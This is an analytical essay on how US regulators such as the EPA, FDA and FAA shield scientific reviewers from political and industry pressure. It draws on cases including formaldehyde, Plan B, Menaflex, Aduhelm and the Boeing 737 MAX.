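Wagner draws on a study in which Feinstein and Hemel used campaign donations to estimate the politics of federal advisory committee members. Of 2,500 randomly sampled appointees, 1,081 had donated at least twice, which was enough for an estimate. Their leanings tended to match those of the administration that appointed them. The typical new member of the clean air committee was liberal under Bill Clinton, conservative under George W. Bush, and liberal again under Barack Obama.

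These figures show that presidents of both parties choose sympathetic advisers. They do not show that the advice was wrong, since conservative and liberal toxicologists can read a study equally well. More than half the sample had no score, and the wider study included non-scientific committees too. In the more direct case of the lead committee, Bush's officials rejected several people whom the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had nominated to its panel on childhood lead poisoning. They instead appointed a professor who had been an expert witness for the lead industry and another member who had been an industry consultant. The new panel rejected the agency's case for a stricter lead standard, a decision the Obama administration later reversed.

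Rules about who may serve can have the same effect without anyone vetting individuals. In 2017 EPA administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees, arguing that they were not independent of the agency. His directive did not bar industry experts whose employers had money at stake. Wagner and colleagues knew of no precedent for excluding grant holders. Some respected scientists lost their seats because they would not give up their research. Courts ruled against the ban in 2020.

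Pruitt's worry about independence had some basis, though his remedy was lopsided, because career staff also have reasons to want friendly reviewers. Government auditors found in 2003 that reviewers "overwhelmingly supported" the Fish and Wildlife Service's proposals for protecting endangered species. The proposals may have been good, but Wagner reports circumstantial evidence that staff sometimes recommend reviewers they expect to agree with them. The available records rarely allow anyone to tell whether reviewers' support is due to the quality of the proposals or the way the reviewers were chosen.

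### Chemical assessments and formaldehyde

The EPA's chemical assessments have had less protection than its air reviews. For decades the Integrated Risk Information System, a programme in the agency's Office of Research and Development, assessed which diseases a chemical causes and at what dose. Other EPA offices and many state governments used its figures to write rules. The programme's scientists worked apart from the offices that regulated the chemicals, but the research office still answered to the EPA administrator.

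The EPA's assessment of formaldehyde, which manufacturers use in wood products, tested this arrangement for years. After a National Research Council panel criticised a draft in 2011, staff began revising it, and by 2018 they had concluded in a new draft that the chemical could cause leukaemia at levels common in buildings containing treated wood. An EPA official told Politico that political appointees, including a former consultant to the chemical industry, were holding the new draft back. According to the official, whose account McGarity and Wagner retell, the appointees conveyed their wishes orally rather than in memos or e-mails. The source was anonymous, but the draft did stay unpublished for years. Unwritten instructions would not have appeared in a contact log, but a fixed publication date would have exposed the delay.

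The EPA finally issued the assessment in August 2024, which concluded that inhaling formaldehyde causes cancer in people. In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agency's chemicals office found that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk under the Toxic Substances Control Act. That finding obliges the EPA to restrict the chemical.

The agency reopened the calculation under President Trump. In December 2025 it proposed to drop the assumption that every dose adds some cancer risk and use a threshold instead. On this view, a level low enough to prevent irritation of the eyes and airways also protects people from cancer. The agency cited outside reviewers who had criticised the earlier method. Opponents pointed to the people in charge, and Wagner notes that the EPA's appointees in 2025 included former lobbyists for the chemical industry's main trade association.

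The dispute going into 2026 was therefore the same as in the solvent example. Competent scientists disagree about thresholds for formaldehyde, so the proposal alone does not prove interference. But the officials who would decide how strictly to regulate the chemical had also taken charge of the assumption that determines how dangerous it looks. The Red Book's two documents were meant to prevent this mixing of roles.

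In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would eliminate the Office of Research and Development, which had written the original assessment, and begin firing hundreds of chemists, biologists, toxicologists and other scientists. It planned a smaller science office under the administrator. The research office had also written the science assessments for air-quality standards, so the closure affected the EPA's best firewall as well.

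Career managers as well as political appointees have altered the EPA's chemical findings. Whistleblowers in its chemicals programme reported that managers had changed staff risk assessments without telling the scientists who wrote them. Wagner suspects that constantly dealing with companies, and having to defend every decision against them, had made some staff more sympathetic to industry's views. A firewall that covers only political appointees would not have stopped those managers.

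### Wagner's two proposals

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, has proposed two quite different remedies. The earlier one, which she proposed with Thomas McGarity, would require by law that other health and environmental decisions follow something like the air-quality process.

Under McGarity and Wagner's plan, policy staff and appointees would help to frame the questions, and any discussion involving the scientists would be on the record. The scientists alone would then review the literature and publish a signed report, which could include dissents, before the policy analysis began. Outside experts with as few conflicts of interest as possible would review the report. Appointees could reject its conclusions but not change its text, and courts would use it as the scientific record in any challenge to the decision. Penalties for breaching the firewall would range from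 public admonishment to dismissal and civil fines.

The plan would also protect the scientists' managers. Career officials would control hiring, assignments and budget requests, and would report to an independent unit outside the agency, perhaps within one of Congress's research or audit bodies. This goes much further than protecting a document, and it is the part of the plan most open to Shapiro's argument that the President must control the executive branch, since an official outside that branch would supervise people within it.

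McGarity and Wagner foresaw that appointees who could not influence the scientists might try to abolish their units instead. Six years later the EPA closed its research office. The closure cannot have been a response to their proposed law, which had not been enacted, but it shows that the danger was real. Their main safeguard was a regular audit by a body such as the National Academy of Sciences. An audit would publicise an attempt to get round the firewall, but it could not stop appointees from closing a unit.

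In her 2025 article, Wagner instead warns against mandatory rules for agency science, and gives firewalls as an example of rules that reformers propose too readily. She argues that political officials would write such rules and could make them bad on purpose. Rigid rules would also stop scientists from adapting their methods and give companies more grounds for lawsuits.

She would instead reward agencies for showing how they did their work. An agency would state which parts of a decision rest on science and explain why that science is reliable, including who wrote it, how independent they were and who reviewed it. It would support this with documents, including a log of contacts that might have biased the findings. She calls this "mandating" transparency, but agencies could decline to take part. Courts would defer more to agencies that took part, and might treat a refusal as a sign that the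 science was weak. She would ideally have Congress also stop agencies from withholding their fact-finding as internal deliberation.

This would shift a burden that now falls on outsiders. In September 2023 Wagner asked the EPA for records of how it had chosen members of its Science Advisory Board, and sixteen months later she had received nothing.

The incentive seems likely to work on an administrator who wants a new rule to survive in court, but it does much less when the administrator wants no rule. The formaldehyde draft sat unpublished for years, so judges had no decision to review. Wagner replies that refusing to release records would attract suspicion and might move Congress to act, though she admits that some administrations have ignored such embarrassment. The 2019 plan's duty to publish the staff report looks like the stronger remedy for delay and suppression. The advantage of the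 2025 plan is that a willing agency could adopt it immediately.

### Values inside the science

Both proposals face the objection that science and policy cannot be separated, because findings contain judgments, as even the battery tests did. The Red Book lists dozens of points at which a standard risk assessment needs a judgment that the data do not supply, such as whether a tumour in a mouse predicts one in a person. Some of these judgments depend on whether it is worse to alarm people needlessly or to leave them in danger, and a toxicologist has no special authority on that question. McGarity and Wagner acknowledge a fear that public health staff may be zealots whose caution goes well beyond what the evidence supports. If so, a firewall would protect their values as well as their findings.

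McGarity and Wagner answer that their firewall separates authors and does not try to separate facts from values. The staff's report would contain judgments, but readers would know they were the staff's, and the administrator could openly substitute others. This answer is good but incomplete. It makes the case for a firewall depend only on scientists' judgments being visible and distinguishable from those of appointees, not on scientists being neutral.

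Scientists can easily show an administrator how a judgment affects the result when there is only one to make. In the solvent case, they can report 200 cancers under the straight-line model and none under the threshold model, and let the administrator choose. Ten such choices, each with two options, produce 1,024 combinations, and no administrator will read them all. The staff must settle most of the choices themselves and report the few that matter most.

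One way to limit their discretion is to agree on default assumptions before anyone knows which chemicals they will affect. Elected officials can then have a say in how cautious the science should be without tilting the result for a particular company. But general rules can be slanted too. In 2018 the EPA proposed to exclude studies from its analyses unless their underlying data were public, with exceptions at the administrator's discretion. Because much research on pollution and health relies on confidential medical records, this apparently neutral rule could have removed some of the best evidence for strict limits. The agency adopted a version in January 2021, and a court threw it out within weeks.

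Wagner concedes that political officials will have the last word on where science ends and policy begins, because deciding what counts as a fact is partly a policy judgment. An administrator could therefore declare the threshold for formaldehyde a policy question and take it away from the scientists. A firewall cannot prevent that, but it can require the staff's report to appear first, stating the assumption they used and their reasons for it. An administrator who prefers a threshold would then have to adopt it under her own name and explain why the staff's choice was wrong.

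## Who signs the decision: drug and device review

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must sign a letter approving it. When the EPA sets an air-quality standard, career scientists report their findings to a political appointee, who makes the decision. At the FDA, career staff normally review the data and make the decision themselves, and the official who signs is usually the head of the office that did the review. An appointee who wants a different outcome has to take the decision away from that official.

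### From the reviewers to the signature

Specialists in medicine, statistics, toxicology, chemistry and other fields each review part of a company's application and write a recommendation. A team leader combines the reviews, the head of the division comments, and the director of the office above the division usually signs the decision.

The procedure differs slightly when a company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), two offices review the first drug of its kind to make this switch, one specialising in the relevant field of medicine and the other in non-prescription drugs. Both directors sign the decision if they agree; otherwise, the director of the Office of New Drugs decides. The head of the FDA's drug centre seldom takes part, and the Commissioner, a political appointee who runs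 the agency, usually has no role.

All these officials sign under delegated authority. The power to approve a switch belongs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates it to the Commissioner, who delegates it further down. GAO notes that this arrangement assumes senior officials agree with their subordinates' decisions. Senior officials who disagree can overrule those decisions.

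The FDA's firewall therefore protects the record of the review more than its outcome. Under a 2007 law, a scientific review of a drug is the reviewer's own work, and neither managers nor the reviewer may change it once it is final. When the FDA approves a drug, the file it publishes must summarize any disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. A director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. FDA regulations also require the file on any significant decision to show the differences of opinion behind it, and they let employees who worked on the matter add memos.

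A company that loses can appeal to the supervisor of the official who decided, then to the next supervisor up. The Commissioner may refuse to hear the final appeal. Staff have a separate route, which can end with an agency board that examines the dispute and advises the Commissioner.

In 2016, Ellis Unger, a career office director, used the staff route to appeal a decision by his superior, Janet Woodcock, the career head of the drug centre. She had decided to approve eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, and he objected because the main evidence came from a trial of only 12 boys. The Commissioner let her decision stand, and the FDA published the memos from both sides.

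### Plan B and the override from above

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best when a woman takes it soon after sex. In April 2003 its maker asked to sell it without a prescription. Outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour that December. The FDA's review staff, the directors of both reviewing offices and the director of the Office of New Drugs agreed. On 6 May 2004 Steven Galson, the acting head of the drug centre, signed a letter rejecting the application.

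Galson was concerned about the youngest users. Only 29 of the 585 participants in the company's main study were aged 14 to 16, and none was younger. He argued that girls of that age control their impulses less well than older teenagers, so results from older teenagers could not be applied to them. He also argued that easy access might lead to unsafe sex. Some colleagues shared part of this concern, including one reviewer who favoured approval but thought the sample was too small to assess risky behaviour.

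The review staff had looked for the missing evidence and found five more studies in which researchers gave women the pills in advance. The staff concluded that easier access did not increase unprotected sex or sexually transmitted disease. In the company's own study, 82 per cent of participants aged 16 or under took the second pill on time, compared with 78 per cent of older participants.

GAO compared the decision with the 67 other over-the-counter switches that the FDA decided between 1994 and 2004. Advisers had considered 23 of the 68 applications, and Plan B was the only one the FDA turned down after they recommended approval. The agency sent companies 94 decision letters on these applications, and the drug centre's head signed only the Plan B letter. Galson acknowledged that the FDA had never before refused a switch because of adolescents' cognitive development.

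The timing of this new argument is harder to defend than its novelty. Career officials told the auditors that their superiors had said in December 2003 and January 2004 that the application would fail, before the two offices finished their reviews in April. Galson denied having decided so early, though he said he was "90 percent sure" by January. Four days before the rejection, he asked a colleague for help with language on cognitive development to support the decision. The order of events suggests that he settled on the outcome before working out the reason.

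The FDA disputed this reading. It said that officials normally discuss alternatives during a review and that senior managers often take part in controversial decisions. GAO replied that it had only reported conflicting accounts of when the decision was made, and that the FDA's examples of senior involvement all concerned prescription drugs. GAO did not examine contacts between the FDA and the rest of the government, so its report does not establish whether anyone outside the agency asked for the rejection.

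The reviews remained unaltered, so the auditors could compare them with Galson's memo. But FDA rules barred the agency from releasing an application's contents before approval unless the company consented. A rejection could therefore keep the reviewers' case from the public.

The next override was public and came from a higher official. In December 2011 Commissioner Margaret Hamburg concluded that girls and women of any age could safely buy Plan B One-Step, a single-pill version, without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered her to refuse the company's application, saying it had no data on the youngest girls who can become pregnant, some of whom are about 11.

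Sebelius had the legal authority to decide, but her scientific case was weaker. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York noted that neither version of the pill had any known serious or long-term side effects. In 2013 Judge Edward Korman of that court found that she had acted for political reasons and ordered the FDA to lift the age limits. The judge could test her reasons because she had given them publicly and under her own name, but his ruling still came nine years after Galson's letter.

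### Menaflex and pressure from Congress

In the Plan B case, the reviewers' own superiors overruled them. In the case of Menaflex, a collagen mesh for repairing torn knee cartilage, a company and its allies in Congress pressured the reviewers' superiors.

Many medical devices reach the American market without proof that they work. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may have qualified by comparison with a still older one, and small differences add up along the chain. ReGen Biologics compared its knee implant, Menaflex, with surgical meshes for other parts of the body, including the shoulder. FDA reviewers objected that none of these meshes had to bear weight as a knee does. ReGen's own trial had also found no clinical benefit over the usual operation, in which surgeons remove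 part of the damaged cartilage.

The FDA rejected the device in 2006 and again in August 2007. That December, members of Congress began calling. *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), an internal FDA investigation, quotes no congressional threat, but the director of the agency's legislative office told investigators he had never seen such extreme pressure from Congress. Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach agreed to a 90-minute meeting with ReGen. The official he put in charge of the matter then had tense daily dealings with the company's political consultant.

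ReGen applied a third time in July 2008, and the reviewers again recommended rejection. Daniel Schultz, the head of the device centre, referred the application to a panel of outside experts, which is rare for a 510(k). Von Eschenbach wanted the panel to meet in about half the usual time, so its members received their papers one week before the meeting instead of three to five.

ReGen had complained of unfair treatment and asked the FDA to keep the reviewers out of the meeting. Schultz barred them from speaking, and officials outside the review team replaced the questions the lead reviewer had drafted for the panel. The reviewers could only pass comments to the FDA's presenter during breaks.

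The panel thought the device was basically safe and about as effective as the meshes it resembled. The reviewers then got two days to reconsider, and all of them still recommended rejection. A separate group of FDA scientists had also recommended rejection after an independent review. Schultz cleared Menaflex on 18 December 2008, and his memo explaining the decision is dated two days later. Neither he nor the official below him answered the reviewers' objections in their memos.

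The FDA investigators found no sign that anyone had interfered with the reviewers' work. No reviewer reported a request to change a recommendation, and the head of the device evaluation office saw it as part of her job to shield them. But she felt pressure herself, and told the investigators she had sensed that the Commissioner wanted a result in ReGen's favour. She had opposed clearance in September but supported it in December. Schultz denied that anyone had coerced him. The file contained so little reasoning that the investigators couldn't tell how much the pressure had mattered.

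ReGen's complaints had some basis. In February 2006, FDA staff met the company to discuss its application without disclosing that they had already rejected it. The FDA's lawyers later agreed with ReGen that the law required a comparison with similar devices, not proof of clinical benefit. The investigators attributed the FDA's conduct to mistakes and confusion but criticised the agency for never looking into the complaints. An early inquiry might have removed the excuse for silencing the reviewers.

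The decision was hard to undo. A new review team and a second panel examined the device, and the second panel had some doubts about whether it worked. In October 2010 the FDA announced that it should not have cleared Menaflex. According to Faegre Drinker's *CDRH "Knees" ReGen by Rescinding Its 510(k)* (2010), the agency now believed that the device served different purposes from the earlier meshes and used different technology. ReGen's chief executive dismissed the whole process and said that the experts on the first panel had been "completely in Menaflex's favor", according to Fierce Biotech's *ReGen says it's fed up with FDA's 'agenda,' refuses hearing*. The FDA forced the device off the market in 2011, and ReGen went bankrupt.

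The company's successor sued and won. The D.C. Circuit (2014), in an opinion by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, held that the FDA could not simply rescind the clearance and should have used the procedure Congress had provided for reclassifying devices, which requires public notice and comment. Judge Nina Pillard dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to make the FDA follow such a long procedure to correct its own mistake.

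The ruling also shows how little American law restricts such contacts. The court said that the bans on private meetings between companies and FDA officials apply only to formal hearings, and a 510(k) review is informal. It considered such meetings generally "a good thing" and speaking up for constituents a proper part of a legislator's job. Members of Congress had lobbied on both sides. The pressure may well have been lawful and still have changed the result. A rule requiring Schultz to answer the reviewers in writing before he signed would have applied here without proof of misconduct.

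### Aduhelm and the working group

In the case of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, the problem was the closeness between the manufacturer, Biogen, and the FDA office that reviewed the drug, rather than pressure from politicians.

Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later, the company's head of research discussed the data at a conference with Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, who suggested a formal meeting. In June the agency and the company agreed to analyse the data together in a "working group".

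The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive e-mail exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. More than 40 were working group meetings, and another 66 were calls and e-mail exchanges that nobody had formally recorded. The true total is unknown because the FDA had no clear record of its informal contacts.

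The count doesn't prove capture, and the committees gave no comparable figure for other drugs. But an internal FDA review from May 2021 also found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". The two sides wrote a joint briefing document for the outside advisers who would judge the drug, which is more telling than how often they talked. The FDA had previously done this only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. In October 2020 FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-written paragraph into the company's part of the document.

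The FDA's statisticians doubted the drug because the two trials gave inconsistent results. The internal review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when FDA offices disagreed so strongly, and that the Office of Neuroscience should have settled the agency's position before writing with Biogen. The advisers received a text in which it was hard to tell the FDA from the company, even though the FDA had not delegated its checks to Biogen's employees the way aviation regulators delegate theirs to manufacturers' employees.

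None of the 11 advisers on the panel recommended approving Aduhelm in November 2020, and an internal FDA council also responded negatively in April 2021. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases. This route lets the FDA rely on a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, with a further trial to follow. For Aduhelm, the measure was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The FDA never asked the advisers whether this reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

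Dunn signed the approval letter on 7 June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned in protest. He had the authority to decide, and he also headed the office that had spent a year working with the company. A firewall that protected only the reviewers' text would have preserved the statisticians' objections without giving them much effect.

The FDA defended its conduct, telling Fortune (2022) that it is "the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" to get the information it needs. Its internal review had found nothing inappropriate in the contacts before Biogen applied, given how badly patients needed a treatment. Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022) reported that the agency was already carrying out the recommendations for reform. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, whose Democratic chairs had opened the investigation,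 asked for a proper record of every substantive contact and a protocol for joint documents, neither of which would stop FDA scientists from talking to a company.

The case for approving the drug also had merit. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and no treatment slowed it. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a large trial. That result made the theory behind the approval more plausible than critics had allowed, although it did not show that Aduhelm worked. Medicare covered Aduhelm only for patients in approved studies, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

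### User fees and review deadlines

Companies pay for much of this work. Until the 1990s, patients and manufacturers complained that the FDA took years to decide, and people with AIDS were dying while they waited. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a major new drug application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The fees fund reviewers, and in exchange the agency commits to deadlines. It aims to decide most standard applications within ten months and urgent ones within six. For wholly new drugs, that period begins after a 60-day initial check.

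A drug does not go on the market automatically when the FDA misses a review deadline, and the agency can extend deadlines. It gave itself 90 more days for Plan B when the company sent in new analysis. But the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry every few years, before Congress renews the user fees, so a manager who lets reviews run late has reason to worry about the budget. Approval times fell by roughly half in the first decade of the user-fee act.

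In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied the timing of FDA decisions on new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2005. They found that once review deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Among drugs submitted since 1993, they then compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

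| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be small or very large. FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter's team published corrections but stood by its main conclusion.

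The drugs may also have differed from the start. Easy applications get through early and difficult ones take all the time available, so safety problems would cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues used more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline, along with evidence that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (interval 1.2 to 3.1). This estimate is smaller than the one from 2008 but more precise, and it comes from a separate team, so a real association is likely. However, none of these studies can fully separate the effect of haste from that of a difficult application.

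Deadlines may be worth having even if they cause some harm. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the fee act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took at most 56,000. The estimate of the loss leaves out drugs that stayed on sale but did harm or didn't work. The study is still a useful corrective, because counts of withdrawals don't include patients who die waiting for a good drug.

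### Vouchers and overrides since 2025

The administration that took office in 2025 has pushed the argument for speed much further. In June 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary announced a national priority voucher and promised companies that receive one a decision in one to two months. Reviewers study much of the application in advance, and senior officials from different fields then discuss it together, as hospital specialists do with a difficult cancer case. Makary argued that much of a normal review is waiting time. The FDA said that its standards would not change and that a review could take longer if the data were weak or complicated.

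Companies can qualify for vouchers by moving production to the United States or cutting prices, not only through a drug's medical promise. In November 2025, obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers on the day the two companies announced price agreements with the White House. Lower prices are a legitimate aim for a government, but the bargain that gave the President a political success also determined how fast scientists had to work.

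The scheme also changed who decides. The Associated Press reported in January 2026, citing current and recently departed staff, that senior officials were voting on voucher drugs and that it was unclear who could legally approve them. Two successive heads of the drug centre, George Tidmarsh and Richard Pazdur, had reportedly declined to sign. Both had left by the end of 2025. If the account is right, the signature worked as a check for a time because an official who doubted the process could withhold it, but this stopped when the task passed to somebody else.

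Reuters reported the same month that the FDA had postponed decisions on two voucher drugs after staff raised concerns. The postponements support the agency's claim that it would not sacrifice safety to the timetable. It is too early to know whether voucher drugs will be worse than others. The deadline studies are only a loose guide, because they covered reviews lasting many months rather than a few weeks.

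Some overrides since 2025 have restricted products instead of speeding them up. In May 2025 FDA reviewers supported approving two COVID-19 vaccines, from Novavax and Moderna, for everyone aged 12 and over. Vinay Prasad, whom the administration had brought in from a university to run the vaccine centre, limited both to people over 65 and younger people at higher risk. He argued in memos that the benefit to healthy younger people was now too uncertain to justify even rare harms. The rules allow this kind of override, and the FDA published his memos along with the staff's reviews, so readers could compare the two positions.

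Career officials have also overridden reviewers, and their career status doesn't guarantee that an override is sound. In 2024, Peter Marks, Prasad's predecessor, overrode reviewers to extend the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same muscle disease as eteplirsen, to patients who can no longer walk. Two teenagers in that group died of liver failure after treatment, and in November 2025 the FDA removed the group from the drug's label.

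The agency has become more open about refusals, which were hard to see in the Plan B case. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of its letters turning down applications, and it later promised to release new ones promptly. In these letters the agency explains its reasons, but it need not mention that a reviewer disagreed.

A refusal to begin a review leaves even less to compare. In February 2026 the FDA told Moderna that it would not review its application for a new flu vaccine, because the main trial had compared the vaccine with a standard one and not with the stronger one recommended for older people. Prasad signed the letter. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that he had overruled career staff who were ready to review the application. His objection to the trial had some scientific merit, but in a full review, staff could have weighed it against the rest of the data. About a week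 after the refusal became public, and after meeting the company, the FDA accepted the application on condition that Moderna run a further study in older people. Moderna could publicise the refusal and press for a meeting. The reviewers had no finished review for the law to protect, and they would have had to challenge their own superiors while new civil-service rules threatened to make career staff easier to dismiss.

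## Separating evaluators from the companies they check: aviation

The D.C. Circuit saw nothing unlawful in ReGen's private meetings with FDA officials, because American law restricts such contact mainly in proceedings that resemble a trial. Most technical review happens outside such proceedings. Separation between evaluator and company is particularly weak at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of its aircraft.

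### Private contact and the law

The strictest rules, in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, apply when an agency decides a case after a formal hearing. Under section 554(d) (govinfo), the official who hears the evidence may not privately consult anyone about a disputed fact or work under the agency's investigators or prosecutors. The investigators may not advise on the decision. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court explained that separating the staff reduces the unfairness of having one agency both bring a complaint and rule on it. Section 557(d) covers outsiders. If a company privately lobbies the decision-maker about the merits, the official must put the message on the public record, and the company can lose the case.

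*Separation of functions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a similar rule for enforcement cases at the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. FAA staff who build a case for fining Boeing should therefore stay away from the official who decides it. But the FAA certifies aircraft without a formal hearing, and section 554(d) exempts applications for a first licence even when there is one, so an engineer can talk to Boeing every day while judging its design.

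Courts once seemed ready to extend the strict approach to ordinary rulemaking. *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (Nathanson, 1977) summarised a D.C. Circuit ruling that officials should not privately discuss a rule's merits with interested parties after proposing it. Four years later the same court was much less strict in a dispute over pollution from coal-fired power stations. It held that the Clean Air Act allowed private contacts as long as the EPA recorded the important ones, and it excused the agency for leaving a meeting with White House officials out of the file (Environmental Law Reporter, *Sierra Club v. Costle*). A commentary at the time, *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (Environmental Law Reporter), predicted that the ruling could lead to private contacts in all informal rulemaking.

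There is a good argument for the looser approach in informal rulemaking. *Jawboning Administrative Agencies* (1980) concluded that restrictions designed for formal cases should not automatically apply to it. A rule for a whole industry resembles legislation, and officials write it better if they hear from the people it will affect. Certifying one company's aircraft also gets the looser treatment, although it is more like a trial because a single applicant stands to gain.

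Meeting logs are a compromise because they allow contact but keep a record of it. A 1993 executive order requires the White House budget office to include agency staff in its meetings with outsiders about a rule and to file the material it receives (GAO 1993). Haeder and Yackee could study lobbying at that office because such records existed. A log is less useful when an evaluator works in the same building as the company and talks with its staff many times a day.

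### Cooling-off periods and rotation

An evaluator who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it without being asked. Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce this incentive. Federal criminal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and it bars former senior officials from lobbying their old agency on any matter for a year. They can still take a job with the company and advise it behind the scenes.

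Moves from industry into the agency also matter. Ali Bahrami ran the FAA office responsible for certifying Boeing's 787, joined the aerospace industry's main trade association in 2013, and returned to the FAA in 2017 as head of aviation safety. Carpenter and Moss would call this suggestive evidence of capture at most. He knew the work, and few people with his experience have never worked for the FAA or the industry.

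Rotating inspectors limits their familiarity with a company, which can make them lenient even if they want nothing from it. The NRC has long limited how many years a resident inspector may spend at one nuclear plant, and American law requires the lead auditor of a listed company to hand over the role after five years. But an inspector who has followed one airline's maintenance for six years will notice things that a newcomer misses, and the FAA has been reluctant to lose that knowledge.

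### Southwest Airlines as a customer

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections fell due. FAA rules required the airline to ground the planes until it had inspected them, but the FAA supervisor in charge of Southwest's maintenance let them keep carrying passengers for about another week. Mechanics then found cracks in several of them.

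The supervisor accepted the airline's report as a voluntary disclosure, which normally spares a company a fine. Voluntary disclosure makes sense because airlines know about faults that no inspector would find, and they report more of them if they don't expect punishment. But it depends on the airline fixing the problem at once. Southwest's manager for dealing with the FAA was a former inspector who had worked under the same supervisor.

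Two inspectors who had objected inside the agency, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, testified before a House committee in April 2008. The hearing drew attention to the FAA's Customer Service Initiative of 2003, which treated airlines as customers and invited them to appeal to an inspector's superiors when they disliked a decision. By calling airlines customers, the FAA implied that inspectors were supposed to satisfy them. An appeal route is reasonable in itself, since inspectors make mistakes and airlines deserve consistent treatment.

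Southwest later paid $7.5 million. In 2009 the FAA stopped calling airlines its customers. In 2011 it barred airlines from using a former inspector as their representative to the agency until two years after that inspector had last overseen them. The House voted to limit a supervisor's posting at one airline to five years, but the bill died in the Senate.

Companies still appealed to higher levels of the FAA after the vocabulary changed. In a survey of FAA safety staff in 2019 and 2020, one employee complained that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

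### How the FAA delegates its checks

The people checking Southwest at least worked for the government, but those who check new designs for FAA certification often do not.

The most detailed account of delegation is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA authorises a company to run a unit of checkers made up of its own employees. Boeing appointed about 1,500 of these checkers, whom the FAA called authorised representatives during its review of the 737 MAX. Boeing paid and supervised them, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they judged whether a part complied with the rules.

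The FAA then divides up the work for each aircraft. In theory it delegates familiar, low-risk items and keeps whatever is new or critical to safety. The company's checkers review the tests and analyses for the delegated items and decide whether the design complies. The FAA reviews some of their work, selected according to risk, issues the certificate, and remains responsible for the result.

Company employees had done such checks for half a century, but until the 2000s the FAA appointed them individually, and a contact at the agency oversaw each one's work. In 2005 the FAA created the present system, which was fully in place in 2009 and lets an experienced manufacturer appoint and manage its own checkers. Boeing's checkers came to deal with FAA specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. The FAA received fewer queries from individual checkers, as it had wanted. One engineer who had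 worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that checkers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this restraint was gone.

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. There were more than 60 checkers for each engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. Removing a bad checker was slow. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites one case, from the older system, in which it took the FAA more than three years.

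### How MCAS passed review

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor although the aircraft had two. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) described this as contrary to an FAA requirement and to long-standing engineering principles.

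In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots could not recover, and 189 people died. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157.

The FAA was meant to review novel functions itself. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting the MCAS software as a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. One of the authorised checkers approved the decision.

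The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents relating to MCAS, but later delegated them to Boeing too. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of the project's 87 tasks to the company. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

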